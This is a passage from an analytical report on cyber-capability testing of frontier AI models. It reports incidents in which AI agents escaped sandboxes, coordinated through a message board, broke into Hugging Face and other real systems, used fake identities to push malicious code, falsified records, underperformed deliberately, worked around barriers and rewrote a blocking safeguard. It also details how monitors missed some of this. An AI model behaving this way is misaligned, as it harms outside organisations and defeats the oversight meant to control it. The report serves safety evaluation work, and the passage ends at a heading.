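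A threshold based on "hardened" targets also rises as defenders use AI to find and fix flaws. The standard protections of an ordinary browser will improve, so a model that reached the threshold in 2026 might not reach it in 2028. That makes some sense if the purpose is to track danger, since the harm a model can do depends on how well its targets are defended. But results from different years are hard to compare unless the developer records which protections were on and how much time, computing and help the model had.

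### Why the inability argument no longer works for the strongest models

In 2024 developers could avoid most of these problems by showing that their models were too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now AISI), set out how to make that argument for cyberattacks. A developer first lists the ways a model could cause serious harm. For each, the developer chooses a proxy task, a safe test that stands in for the real attack, and decides what tools and budget the model should have. The developer then runs the tests and connects each result to the main claim, step by step, so a critic can see which step to challenge.

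Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little skill could use the model to take over a company's network. The proxy might be a small simulated network with weak defences. If the model fails there, even with good tools and plenty of attempts, it should also fail against a real company. The argument works best when the proxy is much easier than the real attack, because this gives the developer a margin for error. The margin was wide in November 2024, when the template came out, because no model could then complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks.

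The strongest models now pass those proxies. When a model passes one, the developer loses its evidence that the model could not carry out the real attack, although passing does not prove that it could, particularly on a defended network. The developer can look for harder tasks that the model still fails, such as Irregular's Elite challenges, but these are few. They are also close in difficulty to the attacks the developer is worried about, so failing them leaves little safety margin.

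A model's failure on the hardest targets does not show that it can't harm a real company, because attackers can choose easier targets. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy and solved only 15% of Irregular's challenges, yet it was one of the two models involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The argument also depends on the model performing as well as it can during testing. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better prompts, more time or different tools might reveal more ability. The model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI told Astra to do worse on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which Astra had underperformed deliberately, but caught nearly all such questions with Sol. On a coding test, the monitor caught none of the cases in which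 Astra had done this. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra.

Astra was following instructions in those tests, and there is no sign that it held back in its cyber evaluations, where its scores were very high. A model can deliberately fail to break into a browser, but it can't fake a break-in if the testers check the result. The possibility of deliberate failure therefore weakens the evidence that an inability argument needs, while leaving evidence of danger mostly intact.

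Developers have largely stopped relying on the argument for their best models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with classifiers that block help with potentially harmful cyber work. It could have released Mythos 5.1 instead, without special cyber protections, and justified this by the model's place in the lower tier. The 2024 template is still useful for a small model that fails ordinary capture-the-flag tasks, as long as the developer repeats the tests when better tools or larger budgets become available.

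## Whether dangerous tests stay within their boundaries

When testers lower an agent's safeguards and tell it to attack something, outsiders depend on the test's boundary to protect them. In July 2026, OpenAI, AISI and several customers of the testing company Irregular each discovered that agents had crossed these boundaries and acted against real people or companies. OpenAI had tried to seal its agents off from the internet, but they broke out. Irregular's customers thought their tests were also sealed off, but the test environment had a working internet connection. AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose and relied on them to attack only the simulated networks.

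### OpenAI's offline test

OpenAI ran the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. Agents working on different tasks were not supposed to communicate. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them use an internal service that stored software packages. Many sandboxes shared this service, which could reach the internet to download packages. The sandboxes' isolation therefore depended partly on a single service outside them.

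OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12, during training, when an agent that was missing a file left a note on the shared service asking others for it. By May 26, agents had used the service to get online. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about activity in the research environment. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff still said there was no need to stop the run.

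The agents' heavy use of the service brought it down on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service. It rebuilt the service, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The leaders of the response did not yet know how much the agents had been working together. By July 8 agents were online again and had set up a new message board.

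From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran commands on 41 servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another company and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 19, an alarm alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research systems, which the agents had also attacked. OpenAI learned of its own role in the intrusion when it connected the two cases the next day. This was nine days after the intrusion began and nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw an agent where it should not have been.

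OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also ran without the classifiers, instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

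SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, described the break-in as a way to steal the answers to the test, but METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. They had worked out early on how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Keeping answer keys off the internet would probably not have prevented it.

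Unsolvable tasks seem to have contributed a great deal. The company used a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the required way. Agents with more computing to spend on reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

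METR investigated only the period from just before the attack to July 13. It did not examine the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The report is good independent evidence of what the agents did. The public has only OpenAI's own account for judging whether the company should have stopped the tests in June, though that account is fairly damaging.

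### Irregular's accidental connection

Irregular builds realistic attack scenarios for several AI developers. In one, a model helps a malicious employee of a made-up company gain access to a production database. The scenario's protections for outsiders were the fictional company and a statement in the prompts that models had no internet access. But the company's name matched a real website, and the internet connection was on.

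Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks invented names against real ones but missed a real website because few people knew of it. Several models mistook the site for part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular thinks the break-ins reveal little about any one model's skill because the site had weak security.

Anthropic began searching its old test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems without anyone noticing at the time. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In the most serious case, the models got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.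 In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the package registry removed it about an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

That review missed a fourth incident, a break-in in January. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months later, while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar severity.

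Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Either company could have caught the open connection by checking before the tests or watching the logs during them. When one company writes the prompt and another builds the environment, each can easily assume the other has checked the boundary.

Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Developers run these tests in very large numbers, so even a rate this low can make an incident likely. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer that ran 10,000 simulations would have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

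Outside experts criticized Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the account never states how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, noted that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human error, the obscurity of the website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching name after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to recheck names continually would directly address only the last. Woodward also complained that without dates or criteria, outsiders could not check the promised improvements.

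### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI's prompts gave the agents no rules for using the open internet. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report listed this among five possible contributing factors. AISI also gave the agents no instruction against deceiving people. It says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

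The first of these actions took place on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed for the test itself.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, about 21% of its 43 runs in total. That is far above the rate Irregular reported, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. An error in some prompts also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task without going beyond its scope.

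| | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was meant to protect outsiders | Offline sandboxes | An offline environment with made-up targets | Instructions about which networks to attack |
| What went wrong | Agents got out through a shared internal service | The internet was on, and one target's name was real | The instructions did not cover the open internet |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, users of two other services, and OpenAI | At least three outside organisations | An open-source maintainer and other people online; no harm found |
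| Time from the start to detection | 8 days for the Hugging Face intrusion | Up to about 7 months | 3 days |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these cases were quite different but had one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored". None of the three had a monitor designed to stop an agent that left the test. OpenAI did get an alarm in June, but staff investigated it and let the run continue. More alarms would not have helped unless people also responded to them differently.

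All three cases also involved tasks that some agents could not complete in the intended way. At OpenAI these were the unsolved benchmark tasks, and at AISI they resulted from the faulty prompts. In the runs that hit the company with the matching name, Claude had struggled to reach its simulated target before it went looking on the internet. Better tasks would probably have prevented some of this, though not all, because AISI saw agents overstep their boundaries even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

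### A live test with the owner's consent

An agent can attack a real network without harming outsiders who haven't consented if the network's owner has agreed to the test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes such a test on a large university network. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the network. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built to direct AI models through this kind of work.

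The university's IT staff knew about the test, reviewed any action that set off the network's defences, and could let it proceed. ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and did better than all but one of the professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

The owner's permission and human supervision protected people here. A mistake inside the network would have affected an organisation that had accepted the risk and whose staff were watching. AISI's agents, by contrast, could reach anyone on the internet, and none of those people had agreed to take part.

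The study does not show that ARTEMIS could be trusted alone on a network. It also provides little evidence of whether the university's defences would have stopped an attack, because staff approved actions that those defences would normally have blocked. The professionals each worked actively for at most 10 hours, whereas a typical security test takes one to two weeks, and there were too few of them for a reliable statistical comparison.

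This kind of supervision would be hard to extend to large benchmarks. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments that led to the July attack, far more than people could follow action by action. Such supervision is much better suited to a small trial on a live network, such as when a developer first gives a new agent to a few approved defenders.

### Realism and isolation

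Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers have it. Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* reports that the company thinks a test without internet access would be less realistic and could hide risks that appear after release. AISI used an open connection for the same reason. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, the developer may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

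In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety lab Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but he thought a purpose-built monitor should have been running from the start.

Others now favour isolation by default. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations with no connection except to the model. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. SANS Internet Storm Center advises treating test environments like those in which analysts run malware, with no route to live credentials or the open internet. AISI now requires a justification for each decision to grant internet access.

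How much realism a test loses offline depends on what it measures. An ExploitGym task comes with most of what the agent needs, so the agent should be able to do most of the work offline. In the offline version that OpenAI used for Astra, an agent might score lower because it lacks a tool that an attacker could easily download, but testers can put common tools in the sandbox beforehand. An attack that begins with research on a company's real employees is harder to imitate offline.

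Isolation can also make a test more accurate. An agent with internet access may find a published solution, and its score then measures searching rather than hacking. In July, many of OpenAI's agents spent their time trying to fool the scoring program instead of solving the task. There is little reason to give agents internet access on benchmarks of this kind.

Testers can also allow limited access, but this has risks too. OpenAI's package service, for example, was meant to give agents the software they needed without letting them onto the internet. OpenAI has since removed it from the environment where these tests run. High-risk tests may now use only a service that provides stored copies of web content, and only where a specific task needs it. This should be safer than a live connection, but many agents still share the service, so OpenAI will have to defend it as carefully as the sandboxes.

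### Independent layers of isolation

OpenAI now requires risky code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. Two barriers restrict network access, one around the sandbox and another around the larger group of computers it belongs to. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can reach.

The layers help most if they fail independently. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of two independent barriers, its chance of getting through both is 1 in 10,000. If both barriers depend on the same vulnerable service, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. OpenAI had many separate sandboxes in July, but they all relied on the same package service, so a weakness in that service affected all of them.

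Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable. Confirming this for every task may be difficult. METR notes that it is not always easy to tell whether a software flaw can be exploited, which is how impossible tasks got into ExploitGym.

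Anthropic also wants prompts to specify what the agent may and may not touch, and to forbid internet use rather than describe the internet as unavailable. That description was wrong in the Irregular tests, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as simulated.

Before the main test, the model should try to escape from the sandbox, because it may find weaknesses that people have missed. This attempt should be closely supervised, offline and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report how. One failed escape attempt is limited evidence about what will happen in thousands of later runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length.

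There is little evidence that the new layers work. Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to harm outside. OpenAI's technical report describes security tests of its new design as under way and gives no results. OpenAI had also tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, so even if the new design passes, the tests would need repeating as models improve. Astra, for example, is far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking the kinds of software that help confine agents.

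### Monitoring during a test

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because the agent is supposed to be hacking. Irregular found that existing tools flag most of an agent's legitimate work as suspicious. A monitor needs information about the scope of the exercise to detect an attack on a target outside it, sometimes after hundreds of harmless steps. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

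OpenAI and Anthropic have tested their newer monitors on records of past incidents. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's live monitor, which checks an action and can block it before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the Irregular tests.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, did worse and would have missed the case in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can reach the wrong conclusion even when the agent is not trying to hide anything. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

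The records may also be unreliable. METR found that, to try to fool the scoring program, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI reported separately that none of the attempts it saw had changed the logs that its scoring programs and monitors read. If so, the monitors would still have worked, but the attempts are a good reason to keep the logs where agents cannot alter them.

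These trials are encouraging, but a developer that tests a monitor on a known incident already knows what the monitor should look for. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this sort of behaviour. Its technical report does not give a false-alarm rate, which matters in cyber tests because staff who get constant false alarms may start to ignore alarms.

Testers could also keep more of a product's ordinary instructions in place. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when run with the instructions and supporting software from its products. To measure what an agent can do, testers must turn off the safeguards that stop it from writing exploits, but they may not need to remove the instructions to stay within bounds. Stricter instructions might make an agent more cautious about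 legitimate attacks and lower its score, so testers would need to measure that effect.

### When to stop a test and when to resume

OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts might have changed the outcome if it had been in force on June 27. The alarm was real and staff had understood a good deal of what the agents were doing, so they would have had to pause the run if OpenAI had put the alarm in the most serious category. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have done that, given how staff judged the alarm at the time.

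The rule also calls for a much faster response than the one on July 19. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained further control over OpenAI's research systems.

A 30-minute pause rule can still be too slow. On July 11, agents obtained Hugging Face credentials and shared them with one another within half an hour of uploading the file that made this possible. They then went from a single server to high-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The rule could have limited that later spread, but it would have prevented the first theft only if an alarm had come earlier.

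Automatic blocking is better for fast attacks than waiting for a person to respond. Anthropic's live monitor blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test if staff do not respond quickly to an alert. Developers can stop tests more readily than products, because a mistaken stop wastes some of a tester's time and computing but does not interrupt a customer's service.

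OpenAI's accounts of the incident do not include a drill or a real case in which staff used the 30-minute rule. AISI's response on July 28 is better evidence that people can stop a dangerous test quickly, because AISI took an hour after the alert to isolate everything. However, the alert came only after its agents had been active online for three days.

There is less guidance on when to resume tests. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7 after closing the routes to the internet it knew about, but agents got online again the next day. It had repaired the service without finding out why agents kept attacking it. OpenAI now decides case by case which tests can resume and plans to specify who may approve a restart. Anthropic resumed cyber tests by outside testers once they had adopted its new practices, but kept some high-risk training tasks on hold until people could review them.

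Neither company has published a standard that a repaired environment must meet before testing resumes. Anthropic's supervised escape attempt could provide one. If OpenAI had run such a test on July 6, with the same model and plenty of time, it might have found the remaining way out before thousands of unsupervised agents did.

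## Whether an agent keeps to its authorised scope

A sandbox protects outsiders only while the agent is inside it. An agent that works on real systems has to be able to reach them, so the safety of outsiders depends largely on whether it stays within its authorised scope. Ability tests do not measure this. The Zero Energy range, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes in full, tests whether a model can find a way into a well-secured network. Whether the model succeeds or fails, the result does not show if it would attack easier targets that it was not authorised to touch.

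Suppose a hospital hires a security company to test its patient portal. The portal is well defended, but the outside supplier that runs its login page is not. A human tester knows that the hospital cannot give permission to attack the supplier. If the company's agent attacks the supplier anyway, vetting the company would not have prevented this, because nobody there asked for anything improper. Developers therefore need evidence of how an agent behaves when the permitted route is blocked and a forbidden one is open.

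### A forbidden target beside a hard task

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a honeypot test from some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks, possibly including impossible ones. It planted a second flag in the infrastructure around the tasks. One hiding place was an internal software package registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking in took about as much work as solving an easier ExploitGym task, so an agent was unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI expects a well-behaved agent to leave such services alone however often it fails at its assigned task.

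OpenAI set its cyber safeguards to observe without blocking. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted honeypot services in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs.

The published figure for Sol varies. OpenAI reported 56% in its announcement two days before the launch and 48% on its launch page for Astra. In an updated test later in September, Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. These differences are small compared with the gap between the two models. Astra again made no attempts in the updated test, and neither did the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

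### What zero attempts can show

Statisticians use the rule of three for results like Astra's. If an agent misbehaves in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance of no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, but cannot rule out a rate just under that.

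In another of OpenAI's tests, agents running on Astra received misleading hints in 151 tasks and never acted improperly, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2%. In a honeypot test, 300 runs without a failure would be consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and a tester would need 3,000 such runs to lower that limit to 0.1%. Even a 0.1% rate could matter, because developers run these agents in very large numbers. It would produce about ten attacks among 10,000 agents, and the agents in July shared what they found with one another.

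The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not fully, because an agent that ignores a honeypot once will probably ignore it again. Running 30 tasks ten times each therefore provides less evidence about hard tasks in general than running 300 different tasks once each.

More important, the limit applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI's test had two planted services and one kind of challenge, so repeating it would not show how Astra behaves when the forbidden route is, for example, deceiving a person.

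How strong a zero is as evidence also depends on the model's training. OpenAI reports that it did not build honeypot exercises to prepare Astra for this test or to reproduce the July incident. Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the test checks whether the effect carries over to an unfamiliar opportunity to exceed its scope. It apparently did, which is better evidence than a good score on a situation Astra had practised. But OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training in response to the incident and then tested for much the same failure, so tests of less familiar failures would be more informative.

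### Tests closer to ordinary work

OpenAI built two of its other tests after Astra's training had finished, so the tests cannot have influenced the training. One checks whether the agent tries to get round a second AI model that has just rejected an action as unsafe. The other checks what the agent does when it meets a barrier such as an access-denied message. Astra never tried to get round a rejection, but it worked around the barriers in 19% of runs. Most of those barriers were low-stakes, but the result is still a good reason not to treat the zero in the honeypot test as evidence that Astra generally stops when blocked.

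| OpenAI's test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking the planted services | 55.4% | 0% |
| Rejected action | Trying to get round the rejection | 5% | 0% |
| Barriers and warnings | Working around them | 64% | 19% |
| Office software | Harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Message board | Following unknown agents' improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
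| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misaligned behaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The message-board test was also prompted by events in July, when agents had used a message board to organise. The agent is given a browsing task and finds a simulated board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Astra engaged with the board unprompted in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. GPT-6 Sol followed them in 11% of runs, although it had scored zero on the honeypot test, as Astra had.

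In its broadest test, OpenAI took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. A language model simulated the tools, so no real system was at risk. Astra received 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, while Sol received 73.

In the flagged cases, Astra exceeded its authorised scope while doing ordinary office work. One user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Another user wanted an urgent change deployed, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that was blocking it. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which is a concern because it is good at using them.

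Two features of the replay make its result less certain. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, so a model that wrote down less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The imitation was also imperfect. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect imitation.

Long jobs add another difficulty because the scope can change while the agent is working. OpenAI tested this for dots, its always-on agents. The dots adapted in all 17 cases where somebody explicitly changed a permission, though a sample that small is compatible with a failure rate of about 16%. They did worse when they had to infer each task's limits from business records and earlier decisions. Moderate violations occurred in 8.6% of samples when there were five other tasks between the first and the last, and in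 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. Security tests can run for weeks and cover many systems, so this result may matter more to defenders than the honeypot result.

### When the model suspects a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Evaluators look for signs of recognition by searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, graded or watched. They can miss an agent that recognises the test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning.

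In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, so the replay probably contained cues that it was a test. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that suspicion stated in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

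Apollo Research found much higher rates of test awareness in its own tests of deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra behaved far better than Sol in one of these tests, falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But the AI publication Transformer quotes Apollo as concluding that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way.

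Awareness of being tested was also common in the honeypot test. Astra mostly reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, yet attacked it in more than half of runs, so suspecting a trap evidently does not guarantee good behaviour.

### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI tested Astra before its release and got a much more worrying result. In July, AISI's agents had attempted a supply-chain attack on a real open-source project. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software that the target uses. The institute built a simulation to see whether Astra would attempt one too. It gave Astra a hard cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, with internet access that appeared to be on by accident. Other language models generated a fake response to every command, so Astra could not reach any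 real system.

According to OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out malicious actions of this kind in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet. It wrote malicious code for projects outside its scope, created fake identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

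In a subset of runs that AISI considered more likely to lead Astra to exceed its authorised scope, Astra discussed the scope in its reasoning every time and still often went beyond it. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission (81%), and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning had correctly identified the messages as automated.

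AISI published a fuller report on September 28, with a headline rate of 29.2%, up from 12% (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes a main set of 90 scenarios, each run five times for up to 200 turns. Many of them simulated a long task already in progress. The increase probably reflects the choice of scenarios more than any change in Astra, and neither figure estimates how often the attacks would happen in normal use. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Trusted access lifts some of those safeguards, however, so the result is more worrying for approved defenders than for ordinary customers.

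### Why the two results differ

Astra attacked nothing in OpenAI's honeypot test but attacked outsiders in at least 12% of AISI's runs. Both results can be right, because the tests offered different temptations. In OpenAI's test, Astra could take a flag from the infrastructure around the test, which is plainly cheating and which its training penalised. In AISI's, it could tamper with a software project to reach its assigned target, which can look like persistence, and that is roughly what a hacking agent is for. This explanation is an inference from the two test designs, but it fits the barrier test, in which Astra also kept going when an obstacle blocked its task.

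One clearer instruction about scope cut the rate of violations from 12% to 0.4%, so a developer could prevent many violations, though not all, by requiring approved users to state what the agent may do online. The lower figure comes from two failures in 500 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.4%, and real customers will often write worse instructions than AISI's.

Suspicion of a test could also have pushed the two results in opposite directions. An agent that suspects a honeypot has a reason to leave it alone, while one that thinks a whole network is simulated may see no harm in attacking it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted real inaccuracies there. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of danger. AISI was still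 studying this when the system card came out.

An agent that behaves well only when it believes its target is real would be dangerous on a live network whenever it mistook that network for a simulation. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation.

The two tests rank the models differently. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, while AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Astra's greater ability may be part of the reason, since such an attack takes many steps and a weaker model may stop at one that Astra can complete.

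### Evidence on Anthropic's models

AISI later ran simulated challenges on a range of models to understand why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that most of the models sometimes carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, and that Mythos 5 did so most often. Mythos 5 had also taken most of the unauthorised actions in July, so the simulated results match what happened on the real internet. This match is weaker evidence than an independent test would give, because the investigation started from that incident.

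According to the models' written reasoning, some runs ended because the attack would be harmful or out of scope, and others because of practical obstacles. AISI treats this breakdown as indicative, since many runs mixed the two. The distinction still matters when deciding whether a model should move to the next stage of testing or release. A model that stopped because the attack was too difficult has not been shown to respect limits, and a more capable successor may continue the attack.

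Anthropic's own system card for Mythos Preview contains similar evidence. According to *Claude Mythos*, a blog post about the card (Rathod, 2026), the rate of test awareness was 29%, and the rate of sandbox escapes in which the model covered its tracks was under 0.001%. The awareness figure is not directly comparable with Apollo's for Astra, because the tests were different. Behaviour as rare as these escapes is hard to rule out with any testing of this kind. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs without an incident to rule out a rate of 0.001%.

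### Internal use as a stage

Some problems will therefore appear only when people use the agent for real work. A developer's own staff are the obvious first users because they can give the agent real tasks and permissions, and if it exceeds its authorised scope, the damage is more likely to fall on the company that chose to take the risk.

Anthropic put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely as an agent within the company. According to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while its staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. It wants developers to rely more on staged deployment,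 live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before a period of restricted internal use. This order makes sense because the tests can catch common failures with little effort, and the restricted period can reveal some that the tests missed.

How much OpenAI can learn from the restricted period depends on how many tasks the agent runs. If serious flags occur at the same rate as in the replay, about one per 1,600 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks would have a 53% chance of producing none. OpenAI would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A large engineering staff could run that many in days.

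Engineers mostly write code and seldom tell an agent to break into a network, so even a long period of internal use provides little evidence about the situation in AISI's simulation. A developer that wants to give the agent to security companies would learn more from a small trial of attacks on networks whose owners have agreed to them and are watching.

### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI regards good alignment as the first layer of protection on Astra's public release and the misalignment monitor as the second. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let the agent continue. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams.

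The reasoning of newer models is harder to monitor, which weakens both the tests that depend on reading it and the monitor meant to catch what those tests miss. Actions are harder to disguise. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot and hide the attack, a monitor that could see the whole record, including actions, caught every successful attempt, though attacks on a honeypot are conspicuous. In a separate sabotage test, Astra once got past such a monitor by presenting a forbidden change as a permitted experiment.

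Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. Some requests through OpenAI's API arrive without anything linking them to the rest of a conversation. The monitor can still check each request and send an alert, but it cannot check the task as a whole or pause it automatically. A security company that builds its own tools on this kind of connection would have to add its own way to stop the agent and have someone watching for alerts.

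## Whether vetting and safeguards prevent misuse

An agent that never leaves its authorised scope is still dangerous if a criminal sets the scope. Developers try to prevent this by vetting the people who want a more permissive version of a model and blocking harmful requests from everyone else.

### What OpenAI's access tiers unlock

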